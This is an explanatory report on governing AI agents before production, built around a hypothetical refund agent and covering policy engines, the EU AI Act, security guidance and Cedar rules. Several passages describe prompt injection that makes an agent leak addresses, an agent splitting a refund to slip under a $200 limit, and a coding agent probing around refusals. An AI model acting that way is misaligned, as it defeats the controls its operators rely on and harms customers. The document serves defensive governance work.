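# Approving AI agents for production: policy governance, coverage measures and residual risk

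## What is being approved when an AI agent goes into production?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can look up a record, move money or send a message. Developers usually build one in a test environment, on invented data, where mistakes do no harm. Going into production means giving the agent live tools and real customers' data, which somebody, often on a security team, must first approve. That person is approving several parts, most of which can change separately, and a range of behaviour that nobody can list in full.

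Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent can read orders, issue refunds and send email, and the retailer's one firm rule for it is that any refund above $200 needs a manager's approval. The example is invented, but Amazon Web Services announced something close to it for its call-centre product on 30 November 2026. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an agent that verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived and issues the refund. It turns to a human only when the sum exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case calls for human judgement.

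### From request to refund

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI agent as a language model plus a harness. The model takes in and produces text, and cannot change an order or a bank account by itself. The harness is the software around the model that turns its output into actions. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls, among other things, what input the model receives, which tools it may call and when it must stop. To use an outside function, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the function's name and inputs. The harness runs the function and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses the next step. A policy is a rule about what the agent may do, written in prose or in code.

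*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete run that shows these parts at work. The run comes from τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of made-up companies. A customer called Chen Silva has received two tablets, needs only one, and wants to return the more expensive one for a refund to a credit card. The agent makes a tool call to find the account by name and postcode, then several more to fetch Silva's details and all four orders. These calls only read data. One of the orders contains a gold tablet at $989.70. The agent offers to refund that sum to Silva's Mastercard, Silva confirms, and the model writes the tool call that would issue the refund.

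The shop's policy forbids this. A refund has to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already holds, and Silva had paid with a gift card. The model had the policy in its instructions and proposed the refund anyway. A separate piece of code between the model and the shop's database stopped it. This code is a small example of a policy engine, the component outside the model that tests proposed actions against the policies. It tests every call that would change something, such as a refund or an edit to an order, and lets reads through. Four tests passed because the order was Silva's, the shop had delivered it, it included the tablet, and the card was on Silva's profile. A fifth test, which compared the card with the order's payment record, failed. The code rejected the call and sent the reason back to the model. Silva called the restriction ridiculous but accepted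 the gift card. The second call passed the tests, and the shop's records changed only then. At the retailer with the $200 rule, the same refund would also have needed a manager's approval.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes agents in general as systems in which "the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." A test score therefore never measures the model alone, and the same model in a different harness is, for a reviewer's purposes, a different agent.

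### What the approval covers

So the name of the model is a poor description of what somebody is approving. For the refund agent, a fuller description has at least these entries:

| Part | In the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier of the language model, beyond its product name |
| Instructions | The standing text that the model receives before every conversation, with the refund policy in prose |
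| Tools | Read an order, issue a refund, send an email, each in a fixed version |
| Credentials | The accounts through which the harness reaches the order database, the payment system and the mail server |
| Data | Orders, addresses and payment methods, plus whatever customers write |
| Policies | Refunds above $200 wait for a manager |
| Degree of autonomy | Smaller refunds go out with no person involved |

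Each entry can change independently, and one of them, the model, can change without any action by the retailer. *AgentAssay* (2026) opens with a hypothetical company whose agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, because the model's provider has silently updated it. Any company that rents its model is exposed to such updates.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a release manifest, a single record of the exact prompts, model identifiers, tool descriptions and other parts that went live together, along with their test scores. If something goes wrong, the company rolls back the whole set. A change to a prompt or tool description goes through release again, even if a learning component inside the system proposed it.

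*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds a way to detect undeclared changes. Each registered agent has a record of its purpose, risk class, owner and tools, along with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's definition. Any edit to the definition changes the fingerprint, and the policy engine compares the current fingerprint with the recorded one at the start of every task. This check would catch an undeclared edit to the prompt, but it would probably miss the Wednesday update, because if the definition holds only the model's name, the fingerprint stays the same when the provider changes the model under that name. A retailer that can pin a fixed model version therefore has good reason to do so.

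Reviewers can learn little about how an agent will use its access from its list of tools and credentials. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of an agent authorised to draft replies to support tickets. To write better replies, it pulls customers' purchase histories, cross-checks their billing and goes through complaint logs. Its credentials permit all of this, although nobody approved it. The refund agent could drift the same way, since the credential that opens one customer's order may well open everybody's. ISACA therefore wants a registry that records each approved tool's owner, business reason, data-access profile, known side effects, version and review date, along with logs of what the agent actually did. ISACA also cites a survey of 383 IT and security professionals, commissioned by the company Oasis Security, in which fewer than a quarter of organisations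 had even documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities.

The last entry in the table is the easiest to overlook. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to sort an agent's decisions into those that a person reviews beforehand, those that a person reviews afterwards, and those that the agent takes alone. For the refund agent, most of this sorting depends on a single dollar threshold. Raising it from $200 to $2,000 would change almost no code but make the system much riskier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) scales its release criteria to the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the domain and the scope of what the agent can do. It also calls for criteria for updating and withdrawing an agent.

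### Why a software release review falls short

A conventional release review relies on reading the code and running tests. Older refund software calls its functions in an order set by a programmer, so a passed test is good evidence of how the software will behave later. Kaptein and colleagues name five properties of agents that weaken this evidence. The same agent can take different paths through the same task, the model picks the tools and their inputs at run time, and the number of steps varies. An agent that can run code may also write itself new tools, and agents that delegate to one another may jointly break a rule that none of them breaks alone. The refund agent cannot run code and works by itself, so only the first three properties apply to it.

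*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper with no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine. But other measurements support the point about varying paths. Uddin and colleagues ran each of 114 retail tasks four times. With the open-weight model GLM-5 in a standard harness, 61.0% of the runs succeeded, but only 26.3% of the tasks, about 30 of them, succeeded all four times. The temperature was set to zero, which is supposed to remove random choice from a model's output. Some of the variation will have come from the simulated customer, which was also a language model, though real customers are hardly more uniform. A reviewer who watched one successful run of a task would have learned little about the next run.

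Tests also miss whatever their writer did not think of. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building agents, reports on a retail agent that passed all ten scenarios its developer had written but failed about two-fifths of a held-out set of tests, on branches of the policy that the ten scenarios never reached. Thin test suites are an old problem in conventional software too, but there a reviewer can read the code and find the branches that the tests skipped. Much of what decides the refund agent's next step is in the model's weights, where no reviewer can read it.

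Other violations arise only from a combination of steps. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read followed by an external email. Either is harmless alone, but together they may carry confidential data out of the company. The refund agent has both permissions and needs them to look up orders and write to customers about them. Suppose a message to the agent contains a planted instruction to look up a stranger's order and reply with the delivery address. Ordinary access control allows both the lookup and the email, because it grants or refuses each kind of action without regard to what came before. Having a person approve each email may not help much either, if the approver sees the message without the lookup that preceded it, or has a hundred more requests waiting. A rule that reliably catches this case has to take the earlier steps into account, and Kaptein and colleagues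 write such rules as functions of the whole path up to the proposed action.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that conventional risk management requires a full list of a system's activities before launch, which is impossible for an agent with a broad remit. Many agents never get past the experimental phase because assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise. Restricting an agent to activities that somebody can list does work, but it narrows the agent's uses. The refund agent is already narrow, yet nobody can list in advance every order, input and combination in which it will use its three tools.

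### What the signature means

Sign-off is a named person's recorded decision that an agent may run in production under stated conditions. It cannot guarantee that the agent will behave well, and sign-off in older fields never guaranteed good behaviour either. The nearest model is *authorization to operate*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a senior official's management decision to let an information system run and "to explicitly accept the risk", based on an agreed set of controls. A sign-off that permits an agent to run but doesn't include accepting the risk leaves nobody responsible for it.

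The signer accepts the residual risk, which NIST's *residual risk* entry defines as the portion of risk that remains after controls or countermeasures are in place. For the refund agent, this includes every mistaken refund of $200 or less, since no manager sees those. A person has to answer for this risk because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, there is no way to sanction an AI.

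The signer still has to make this decision even when test results are good. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence: how the agent behaved under test, the quality of the instructions and information around it, its compliance with the applicable rules, and the organisation's ability to monitor, audit and control it. In this scheme, a missing piece of mandatory compliance evidence blocks the release however well the agent performed. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software computes the resulting score, but an organisation can separate the four kinds of evidence without using that score.

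A signer can be wrong about whether an action gets checked. In the Silva run, the policy engine checked the refund but not the message before it, in which the agent offered to pay the refund to the Mastercard. The shop's policy barred the agent from honoring that offer, but the message was sent because the engine checked only calls that change records. The refund agent has the same gap if the retailer checks calls to the refund tool but not emails.

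The check can also be in place but enforce the wrong rule. Suppose the retailer's code compares each refund with $200, but the managers who asked for the rule meant $200 per order. If a customer returns three items from one order at $150 each, the agent issues three refunds, and the company pays out $450 without a manager knowing. The policy engine checked each call and worked as its programmers intended. Uddin and colleagues, who wrote 12 tests by hand for the retail domain, acknowledge that their system will not catch errors caused by a forgotten test or an ambiguous sentence in the policy.

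An agent may still do its job badly even when every action is checked against the right rules. Uddin and colleagues sorted the failed runs of agents using their system in four service domains, three of which had the policy check. In 70.3% of the failures, the agent never took a required action, often because it passed the customer to a human as soon as a case became awkward. In another 20.4%, it made the right tool call with the wrong inputs. The remaining 9.3% fell into several categories, including policy violations. A refund agent that failed in these ways could follow all the retailer's rules and still turn away a customer who was owed $60.

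## What do standards, regulators and industry checklists require before launch?

Most published guidance on launching AI agents is voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which will require evidence before launch for some AI systems. Those requirements don't start until December 2027, and the refund agent probably falls outside them. The voluntary guidance comes from national cybersecurity agencies, the government of Singapore, professional bodies and security software companies. These documents recommend many of the same records and controls, but few set a numerical threshold for an agent to meet.

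### The law that will bind some agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the Act's existing definitions cover them, so an agent falls under the same rules as any other AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the same interpretation, but adds that an agent's ability to call tools and plan over several steps increases certain risks, and that these risks need separate analysis in practice.

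What the builder of an agent must show depends on the agent's purpose. Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into that class: AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, and AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The examples of high-risk uses in the Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting CVs, scoring exams and scoring credit, none of which resembles paying refunds.

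The same refund agent could become high-risk if the retailer also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, because that comes close to credit scoring. Under the draft guidelines, a company that changes a purchased system's purpose to a high-risk one may take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An agent also counts as high-risk under the draft if its manuals and advertising present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes those uses. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

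Article 9 contains the main requirement for evidence. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider must therefore decide before testing what to measure and what failure rate to tolerate. For a refund agent, a hypothetical limit might be one wrong payment in a thousand test cases. The article sets no figure and requires only that the thresholds suit the system's purpose. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article gives no scale for judging it. A provider could set a lenient threshold in advance and pass its own test, and an authority that disagreed would have to argue that the threshold was inappropriate.

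Article 9 also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Even if the refund agent were high-risk, the article would not cover a mistaken payout of $150, because the loss would be the retailer's own. It probably would cover sending a customer's address to a stranger, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

Other articles cover oversight and records. The European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the people supervising a high-risk system can override its output and stop it safely, using a stop button or something similar. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal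 use creates a risk. It must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, one of the few specific numbers in these articles that a reviewer could check an agent against.

None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Older papers give 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses, which was correct until the EU amended the Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

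One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general wording into technical specifications that engineers can follow. A system that conforms to such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard to consult when choosing a probabilistic threshold for an agent.

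### Official advice

In the United States, the nearest thing to a compulsory launch review is the authorization to operate, which federal agencies need for their own information systems. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, the system's owner gives a senior official a plan of the security controls, an assessors' report on whether the controls work, and a list of open weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official then decides whether to authorize the system, but the framework sets no passing score. The process doesn't bind a private retailer. NIST wrote its catalogue of controls before AI agents were common, and in August 2025 it proposed supplements for AI, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents.

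*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) gives advice specifically for agents. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guidance is advisory, and its starting position is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests that, before giving an agent a repetitive process, organisations ask whether they could drop the process instead.

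The refund agent may not qualify as low-risk. The sums are small, but the agent moves money and reads names, addresses and payment methods. The agencies advise sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but give no cut-off for "low-risk". A cautious reviewer would probably let the agent handle refunds only after restricting its access to the current customer's orders.

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the retailer's situation. A company lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier, reviews the component's privileges poorly and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps using stored permission decisions, so the attacker can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing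 and refunds.

The agencies' main remedy is to have a central policy engine decide afresh whether to allow each request. They also advise keeping a registry of agents, refusing access to any agent not on it, and regularly checking it against the agents actually running. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, and the agent should not have write access to its own logs. For the launch, the agencies recommend starting with limited access and autonomy, extending both as evidence comes in, and having a tested way to return to an earlier version.

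In the guidance, the agencies warn that test results may change with small differences in wording or from one scenario to the next, and they call reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible" with existing methods. They still want extensive testing, including having the organisation's own staff attack the agent. But they advise planning as if the agent will misbehave anyway, and putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. For the retailer, this is an argument for small limits and refunds that it can recover, whatever the agent's test scores are.

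Singapore also has a framework for AI agents, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks at the outset, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly. The last part fits an office assistant better than the refund agent, whose users are customers seeking refunds. The authority revised the framework on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

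The Singapore framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from someone else. For example, a retailer in Singapore that ignored the framework would still have to answer for an address its agent leaked.

### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). The list catalogues threats but sets no standard for release. Other organisations build on it. For example, the banking-software foundation FINOS includes it in an AI governance framework (FINOS, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*).

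The ten categories are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Security teams can use them for threat modelling, or working out how an attacker might cause each kind of harm. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* recommends doing this before any agent goes live.

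The exercise would be fairly short for the refund agent. It cannot run code and doesn't communicate with other agents, so the risks of code execution and communication between agents don't apply. A customer's message with a planted instruction is a case of goal hijack, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists first. The exploitation of human trust is easier to miss. Tenable describes it as an agent's polished explanation misleading a person into approving something wrong. This could happen with refunds above $200, because the retailer's control is a manager who reads what the agent has written.

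OWASP's general principle of "least agency" is that an agent should have only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task needs. This goes further than the older principle of least privilege, which limits what a program can access. A refund agent with the narrowest possible credentials may still have too much agency if it can issue refunds all day without oversight. The principle doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much, so a retailer could defend a refund limit of either $50 or $200 as the minimum the task needs.

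None of the ten OWASP categories covers a badly written rule. A reviewer might file the three $150 refunds on one order under tool misuse, but no attacker was involved and the agent used the tool as the rule allowed. Several vendors advertise that their products cover the OWASP list, but even full coverage would not address this case.

### Checklists for the approval meeting

Industry checklists are not binding, but they offer more practical help to a reviewer who must decide on an agent soon. ISACA asks whether the reviewer can trace the chain of delegation, which tools the agent can call, whether anyone monitors the access it actually uses, and whether the organisation has a minimum baseline for all agents.

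To answer the delegation question, the reviewer picks one completed task and tries to trace it from the last step back to the human request that started it. At the retailer, the reviewer starts with a payment on a customer's card and works back through the tool call and the order lookup to the customer's message, noting which credentials the agent used at each stage. If the payment system records all refunds under one shared account, the reviewer can't complete the trace and has found a problem before launch.

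As a minimum, ISACA recommends a short record for every production agent. The record covers the agent's owner and purpose, the actions it may and may not take, how the organisation handles exceptions, and how it will retire the agent and remove its access. In highly regulated settings, ISACA would also add rules for keeping evidence and periodic tests that the controls still work. It sets no pass marks for any of this.

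Vendors are more willing to give numbers. *The CISO's AI Agent Production Approval Checklist* (Rozen, 2026) sets out seven gates for a chief information security officer (CISO): an inventory entry, a baseline of normal behaviour, a comparison of declared with observed access, a worst-case scenario, detection of AI-specific attacks, a tested response, and triggers for reapproving the agent. Rozen, the chief executive of the security vendor ARMO, assumes that the buyer already has software for monitoring agents at run time.

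Agents with more autonomy require more evidence, from tier 0 for an agent that only retrieves documents to tier 4 for one that directs other agents. The refund agent writes to the payment system, so it is in tier 3, which requires at least two to three weeks of observation, during which the agent must use every declared tool. Rozen gives no data to justify the length of the observation periods and says that coverage matters more than time, so ten days in which an agent used all seven of its tools are better than three weeks in which it used four. The observation should also include repeated runs of the same kind of request.

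The most distinctive part of the checklist is its comparison of the access an agent has with the access it uses. In an ordinary review, engineers list the permissions an agent needs and security staff read the list. Rozen would also compare that list with a record of what the agent actually used. In the checklist's hypothetical example, an agent has permission to use 47 APIs and uses three. The CISO can then remove access to the other 44, require a written reason for each, or record that they accept the gap and set a date to review it. Rozen calls this the most commonly failed gate in the industry but gives no figures to support this.

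The idea is still good, and it would take the retailer little effort. Comparing tools would show no difference, because the refund agent declares three and uses all three. The retailer would need to compare the data the agent can access with the data it has accessed. It might find that the agent's credential covers every order in the database but has only been used to open orders belonging to customers in the current conversation. The retailer could then narrow the credential.

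However, observed use is an imperfect guide to what an agent needs. If no customer claims more than $200 during the observation period, the path to a manager will look unused, but removing it would be a mistake. Observed use can also make unneeded access look normal. If an agent has read strangers' orders since its first day in testing, those reads are part of its baseline. Someone has to compare the record with the agent's purpose to notice them, which is closer to what ISACA recommends.

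Rozen wants engineering and security to sign a document that describes the worst-case scenario and names the tables, systems and costs involved. The document must assume that an attacker persuades the agent to use its legitimate powers, and it must count everything the agent can reach across all customers. At the retailer, the scenario would include every address in the order database. It would also include a long series of $200 refunds, because the rule limits each payment but not the daily total.

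The response gate requires staff to kill, pause or quarantine the specific agent in a test environment at least once and record what happened. To test detection, someone prompts the agent to call an unexpected tool and examines the resulting alert. Both tests are inexpensive, and a retailer could run them without buying anything from ARMO.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist* (2026) is narrower and reads much like a product sheet, comparing each "traditional approach" with what a "unified identity platform" can do. It calls for every agent session to be tied to a verified human identity and for a person to approve sensitive operations, such as spending more than $1,000. It also suggests replacing credentials automatically, for example every 90 days. Both figures are examples, and the checklist gives no reasons for them.

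### Common ground

The documents have a few basics in common, though they differ in origin and legal force. The AI Act column applies only to high-risk systems.

| | ASD's ACSC | EU AI Act | ISACA | Rozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A trusted registry, with no access for unlisted agents | An EU database, which public bodies must check before using a system | A basic record for each agent and a registry of tools | An inventory built from run-time data |
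| Owner | Risk ownership and legal accountability in written policy | Competent people with authority over the system | A current owner for each agent and tool | A named engineering owner and security reviewer |
| Least privilege | Minimum access for the task, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions | No explicit rule in Articles 9, 14 or 26 | Only the permissions a tool needs | Removal, justification or recorded acceptance of unused permissions |
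| Logs | Tool use, decisions and changes of privilege | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Tool calls, data accessed, changes made and exceptions | A baseline of tool calls, network traffic and data access |
| A way to stop | Interruption during a task and a return to an earlier version | A stop button or similar, and a duty to suspend use | A plan for retiring the agent and removing its access | Kill, pause or quarantine, with a rehearsal |

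A reviewer can check most of these requirements by asking for evidence, such as the registry entry or the record of the rehearsal. That makes them a reasonable minimum even for a retailer that isn't legally required to meet them. But the table also shows that the same word can mean a retirement plan in one document and a stop button in another. The difference matters because an agent that is paying out money overnight may need to be stopped immediately, and a retirement plan is a weak substitute for a stop button in that case.

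### What companies do in practice

Survey evidence on approvals is thin, and the available figures mostly concern written policies. One example is the Oasis Security survey on AI identities, which ISACA cites. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports another, a Strand Partners survey of European businesses commissioned by Amazon Web Services (AWS). In that survey, 24% had a documented approach to responsible AI use and 10% had a data governance strategy. The Cloud Security Alliance checklist opens with the claim that 91% of organisations are deploying agents and nearly half lack formal oversight, but it names no survey for either figure.

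These figures suggest that formal rules are far less common than the guidance recommends, but none of them measures the share of agents that went live with a security team's approval. Teams at a company with a written policy may still launch agents without asking, and the security chief at a small company with no policy may review every agent. The sponsors also sell products or services in this market.

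Interviews for the AWS report *Reimagine 2026*, which Markovic summarises, may help explain why teams skip the review. AWS spoke to 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months. Some of the organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. AWS has an interest in faster approval because it earns money when customers launch quickly, but the problem is real for anyone who writes a long checklist. Requiring three weeks of observation may produce better evidence about the agents that teams submit for review, but teams may also submit fewer of them.

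Bradesco, a Brazilian bank and one of the interviewed companies, sorts its projects before the review starts. Its chief data officer, Rafael Cavalcanti, built a decision tree that assigns each project a risk level and a set of controls based on whether it uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. An agent that summarises public documents overnight could then pass quickly, leaving the security team more time to review one that pays refunds.

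### How much checking is enough, and are the rules right?

The guidance helps much less with enforcement coverage, the share of an agent's executed actions that pass an enforcement point. The six agencies want a central decision on each action, which would mean 100% coverage, but they don't explain how an organisation should measure coverage or what it should do if it reaches only 95%. They do warn that tools may act outside what the system monitors, so a policy engine's log could look complete even though some actions never reached the engine. Rozen defines coverage differently, as the share of declared tools that the agent used during observation. An agent can use all three of its tools in testing while the policy engine checks only one of them.

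Whether the rules are correct gets even less attention. The agencies advise organisations to verify that an agent's use of tools matches "documented security policies", and to write clear objectives with explicit prohibitions. Both recommendations assume that the written rules match what the organisation intended. ISACA comes closer to checking this when it asks an auditor to decide whether an action was within the intent behind the approval. But the auditor does this after an alert about an action outside the agent's authorised limits, and a refund that the written rule permits would not trigger that alert, even if the organisation never intended to allow it.

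A simple form of evidence would be a set of example orders, each with an expected outcome that the managers agree on before anyone runs the rule on them. ASD's ACSC, ISACA and Rozen don't ask for anything like this. The retailer with the miswritten $200 rule could have an up-to-date registry, a named owner, narrow credentials, full logs and a working stop button. Its monitoring software would still record three $150 refunds on a single order as normal behaviour during three weeks of observation.

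## Where are an agent's rules enforced, and what does a central policy engine do?

A retailer can put its $200 rule in the agent's instructions, in the access rights of the agent's accounts, in the harness, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system. A rule in the instructions only makes a bad payment less likely, but in some of the other places it can stop the payment. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that the industry has converged on enforcing rules outside the model, when the agent acts. A central policy engine does this for all of a company's agents.

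### Five places for a rule

An agent's instructions are the easiest place to put a rule. The model will usually follow a sentence about refunds above $200, but if it doesn't, nothing in the prompt can stop the tool call. Microsoft considers prompts weak protection partly because the model receives them in the same stream of text as customers' messages and retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may have written. Kaptein and colleagues treat a prompt as a way to make violations rarer and don't count it as enforcement. The rule is still worth including in the prompt, because the model will then propose fewer refunds that another layer has to refuse.

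Access rights can block an action whatever the model writes. For example, an agent can't issue a refund if its account has no permission to. But ordinary access rights are coarse, so permission to issue refunds usually covers a $20 refund and a $2,000 refund alike. Access rights also don't take earlier steps into account, so an agent allowed to look up addresses and send email could look up a stranger's address and then email it out.

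Checks inside the harness can be much more specific, like the five tests that caught the refund to Silva's Mastercard. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for such checks, whose rules each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule could be triggered by a payment, check whether the amount is above a threshold and, if so, ask the user to confirm. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) similarly separates actions the model proposes from actions the surrounding application authorises, but offers no formal guarantee of safety.

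Harness checks are part of the agent's own code, so an agent that can write and run code could in principle bypass them. The refund agent can't write or run code, so for the retailer the bigger problem is duplication. If the company also has a telephone agent that pays refunds, changing the rule from $200 to $150 means finding and editing every copy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* likewise argues that hard-coded checks are sturdier than prompts but become difficult to audit once they are scattered across many tools.

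A gateway checks calls on the network, between the agent and every tool it uses. Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, compares this arrangement to a box with a single hole. The agent's runtime environment blocks network traffic to any other destination, so the agent can't bypass the gateway. Without that block, if the payment system also accepts calls directly from the agent's machine, the $200 rule applies only to calls that go through the gateway.

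Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, uses refunds to show why the box is useful. If it enforces the rules that no refund exceeds the purchase price and each order gets only one refund, the company can calculate its largest possible loss without considering what an attacker might get the model to write. This calculation assumes that the tools have no unexpected side effects. If a refund tool also cancelled the rest of the order, the gateway's rules couldn't prevent it, because the cancellation would happen behind the gateway.

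The operating system is the lowest layer, and it matters most for agents that run code. A gateway may treat "run this script" as one tool call, even if the script deletes files and opens connections. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a scripting environment in which scripts have no built-in access to the machine and a policy check precedes each system operation. This can stop a file deletion inside a script. But operating systems work with files, processes and connections, so they can't enforce rules about orders or refund limits. For the refund agent, this layer mainly serves to block all network access except to the gateway.

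### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer returns a coffee machine and the refund agent proposes to pay back $240. At a gateway with a policy engine attached, the request goes through five stages.

The gateway first identifies the sender from a token in the request. The token comes from the company's identity system and might name the sender as "refund-agent". AWS stresses that the model can't invent or alter the token's claims.

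The proposed action comes next. It consists of the tool's name and its inputs, such as the order number and the amount. The model wrote these inputs, so they could be wrong. The $200 rule still works if the amount is wrong, because the engine checks the same number that the payment system will pay out. An input that only describes the world, such as the purchase date, deserves less trust.

The engine then looks for rules that match. The retailer's two rules could look like this in Cedar, the open-source policy language that AWS developed:

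```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amountCents <= 20000
};

forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
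    < context.system.now
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool call, and the resource is the gateway (a real policy would give its full identifier). The first rule permits the refund agent to pay up to $200. The second forbids refunds more than 90 days after the purchase. It is an addition to the retailer's policy, based on one of AWS's examples. The amounts are in whole cents because Cedar's decimal function reads numbers from text and generates an error if the text has no decimal point, as in "200".

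The fourth stage is the decision, and the engine refuses the $240 refund. No rule forbids refunds above $200, but no rule permits them either, and Cedar denies any request that no rule expressly permits. This is called default deny, and it makes missing rules easier to notice. If the retailer adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the tool doesn't work, and somebody will complain within the day. If the engine allowed requests by default, the tool would be open to every request, and the mistake might go unnoticed for months.

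A $150 refund on an order from four months ago matches both rules. Cedar denies it because a forbid always overrides a permit, regardless of the order of the rules. A reviewer can therefore read a forbid rule alone and know that Cedar will deny every request it matches. If later rules could override earlier ones, the reviewer would have to read the whole set to confirm any prohibition, and a colleague could accidentally cancel one by adding a broad permit.

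Permits don't have this property, and a permit that looks fine can have no effect. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule overrides the first, so gold customers get no refunds.

A refund can pass the 90-day rule with a false order date. As in AWS's version, the date is one of the tool's inputs, so the model supplies it, and the model may get it wrong or copy a false one from a customer's message. The retailer should have the refund tool look up the date itself.

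The last stage is the log entry. For the coffee machine, a useful entry would contain the time, the agent's identity, the tool and its inputs, the refusal and the version of the rules. Joshi and colleagues' prototype records the matching rule and a fingerprint of the whole policy set, so an investigator can tell which rules were in force on a given day. It stores the names of the request's attributes without their values. That protects customers' data, but an auditor couldn't tell from the log that the agent had asked for $240. Kaptein and colleagues suggest splitting the record so that auditors can see the decisions, while access to the contents is more tightly restricted.

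After the refusal, the model chooses another step. It may hand the case to a manager, as the retailer hopes, or request two refunds of $120, each of which the first rule permits. A model can do this without ill will, simply by trying to finish its task. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described a coding agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals, until the user could no longer tell whether it still respected the limit.

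### A policy as a function

Kaptein and colleagues offer a formal way to describe what a rule can take into account. They define each policy $j$ as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0, 1].$$

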